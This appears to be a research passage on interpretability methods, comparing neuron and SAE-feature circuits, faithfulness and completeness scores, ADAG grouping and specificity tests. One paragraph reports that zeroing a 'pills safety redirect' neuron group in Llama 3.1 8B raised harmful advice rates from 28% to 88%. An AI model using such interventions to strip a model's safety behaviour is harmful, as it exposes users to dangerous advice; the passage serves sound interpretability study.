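A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together account for a model's behaviour on a task. Early results favoured learned features over neurons. Shi and colleagues recount that about 100 features explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

Arora and colleagues found two reasons for this gap. Earlier studies scored coordinates of the MLP output, and switching to hidden activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Those studies also mostly used integrated gradients, which still left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. With RelP, which freezes the nonlinear functions during the backward pass, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores in Llama 3.1 8B, comparable to SAE features.

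The first of those scores is faithfulness. Let $m$ be the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "circuit" means that every neuron outside it takes its average activation, and "nothing" means that all neurons do. The second score, completeness, has the same form but sets the circuit's own neurons to their averages and leaves the rest alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

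Neither faithfulness nor completeness measures specificity. Suppose that on a subject-verb agreement task, the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8, ablating the circuit leaves 0.2, and ablating everything leaves 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. If ablating the same neurons also cut the logit difference on a pronoun task from 5 to 1, both scores would stay the same, because they use only the agreement sentences.

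Average ablation also makes the circuit look more self-contained than it is. A neuron that helps the model produce verbs in general has almost the same activation after singular and plural subjects, so fixing it at its average changes little. The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural, but the model needs many others to produce a verb at all.

For the Dallas question, the researchers kept only the 23 of 257 neurons with meaningful descriptions, which favours neurons that look specific and leaves out 91% of the circuit. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand. They then picked a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each of the six groups and rescaled its neurons. Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name capitals of other states. These effects match the labels, but the tests do not show what the same neurons do outside questions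 about capitals.

### Grouping by attribution

ADAG, the later pipeline by Arora and colleagues, replaces the manual sorting with an algorithm. For each neuron on each prompt, it records how much every input token contributes to the neuron and how much the neuron contributes to each leading output token. If $s$ is the similarity of two neurons' input profiles and $t$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

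$$\frac{2st}{s+t}.$$

With $s=0.9$ and $t=0.1$, this gives 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. Two neurons must therefore respond to similar tokens and have similar effects to be grouped together. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and divides the neurons into groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had opposite effects on all the outputs, compared with 10–23% of pairs with standard clustering methods.

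Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes tricks Llama 3.1 8B into giving dangerous advice about leftover pills. Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful. Zeroing 13 neurons in a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%. Zeroing a group of 51 other neurons lowered it to 0%, but those neurons seem to handle instruction-following in general. Someone who measured only harmful answers could mistake that group for one highly specific to dangerous advice.

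ADAG puts each neuron in only one group, so grouping doesn't divide a polysemantic neuron. A group can still be more specific than its members when someone only reads its activations. Suppose one neuron fires for Ireland and music, and another for Ireland and chemistry. Both firing together is good evidence of Ireland, but zeroing both also affects music and chemistry. To benefit from the combination, an intervention would have to act only when both neurons are active, or remove only the pattern they form together, as ablating an SAE feature is meant to do.

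How researchers form the groups also matters. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) switched off groups of units in an image transformer and compared the damage to a target class with the damage to a randomly chosen other class. Switching off groups based on the units' contributions to the output harmed the target more. In the deeper half of the model, switching off groups based on activations harmed the other class more. This favours using attribution rather than activation to find groups, although a random class will usually be unlike the target, which makes this an easier test of specificity than a comparison with a similar class.

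Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build circuits for parts of a picture, such as the flags or the sky behind a scoreboard. They start from channels that respond unusually strongly to the picture. They then add a channel from the next layer if zeroing the earlier channel lowers its activation and the two share many of their most activating images. Removing the circuits' channels lowered the average logit in four image networks by 8.60, compared with 1.74 for equally many channels outside the circuits and 2.35 for random ones.

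These drops show that the channels matter to the picture as a whole, but not that the flag circuit matters only for flags. In one example that goes a little further, a network had mistaken a schipperke, a black dog, for a football. Switching off a circuit related to footballs raised the score for the correct breed, as did amplifying one related to the dog. A systematic test would switch off each concept's circuit in turn and measure the effect on all the other concepts.

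### A comparison that would decide

The model computes with neurons directly, so using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Many studies compared learned features with hidden-state coordinates or MLP outputs, which are poor stand-ins for neurons. But there are also good reasons to use learned features, since neurons become less coherent below their highest activations and some narrow concepts have no neuron of their own. Much of the debate over which to use is about circuit size, labels or reconstruction, and a unit can do well on all of these without being specific.

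A decisive experiment would compare off-target effects at equal damage to the target. For each kind of unit, researchers would adjust the intervention until the loss on target concept A rose by a fixed amount $d$, and then record the largest rise on any competing concept B:

$$\text{off-target}(d)=\max_{B\neq A}\Delta_B\quad\text{when}\quad \Delta_A=d .$$

Researchers would take the units from the same MLP layer, select them with the same attribution score on the same texts, and test them on new texts that include near competitors. They would suppress each kind of unit both fully and partially, and they would also test a version of the neurons that acts only above a threshold. For SAE features, they would subtract the damage caused by the SAE's reconstruction alone and repeat the experiment with SAEs from several training runs.

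If thresholded neurons matched the features at every $d$, the advantage of features in earlier studies would come from ignoring weak activations. If features still did less off-target damage, especially for concepts that no single neuron represents, this would be good evidence that learning new units separates concepts that share neurons.
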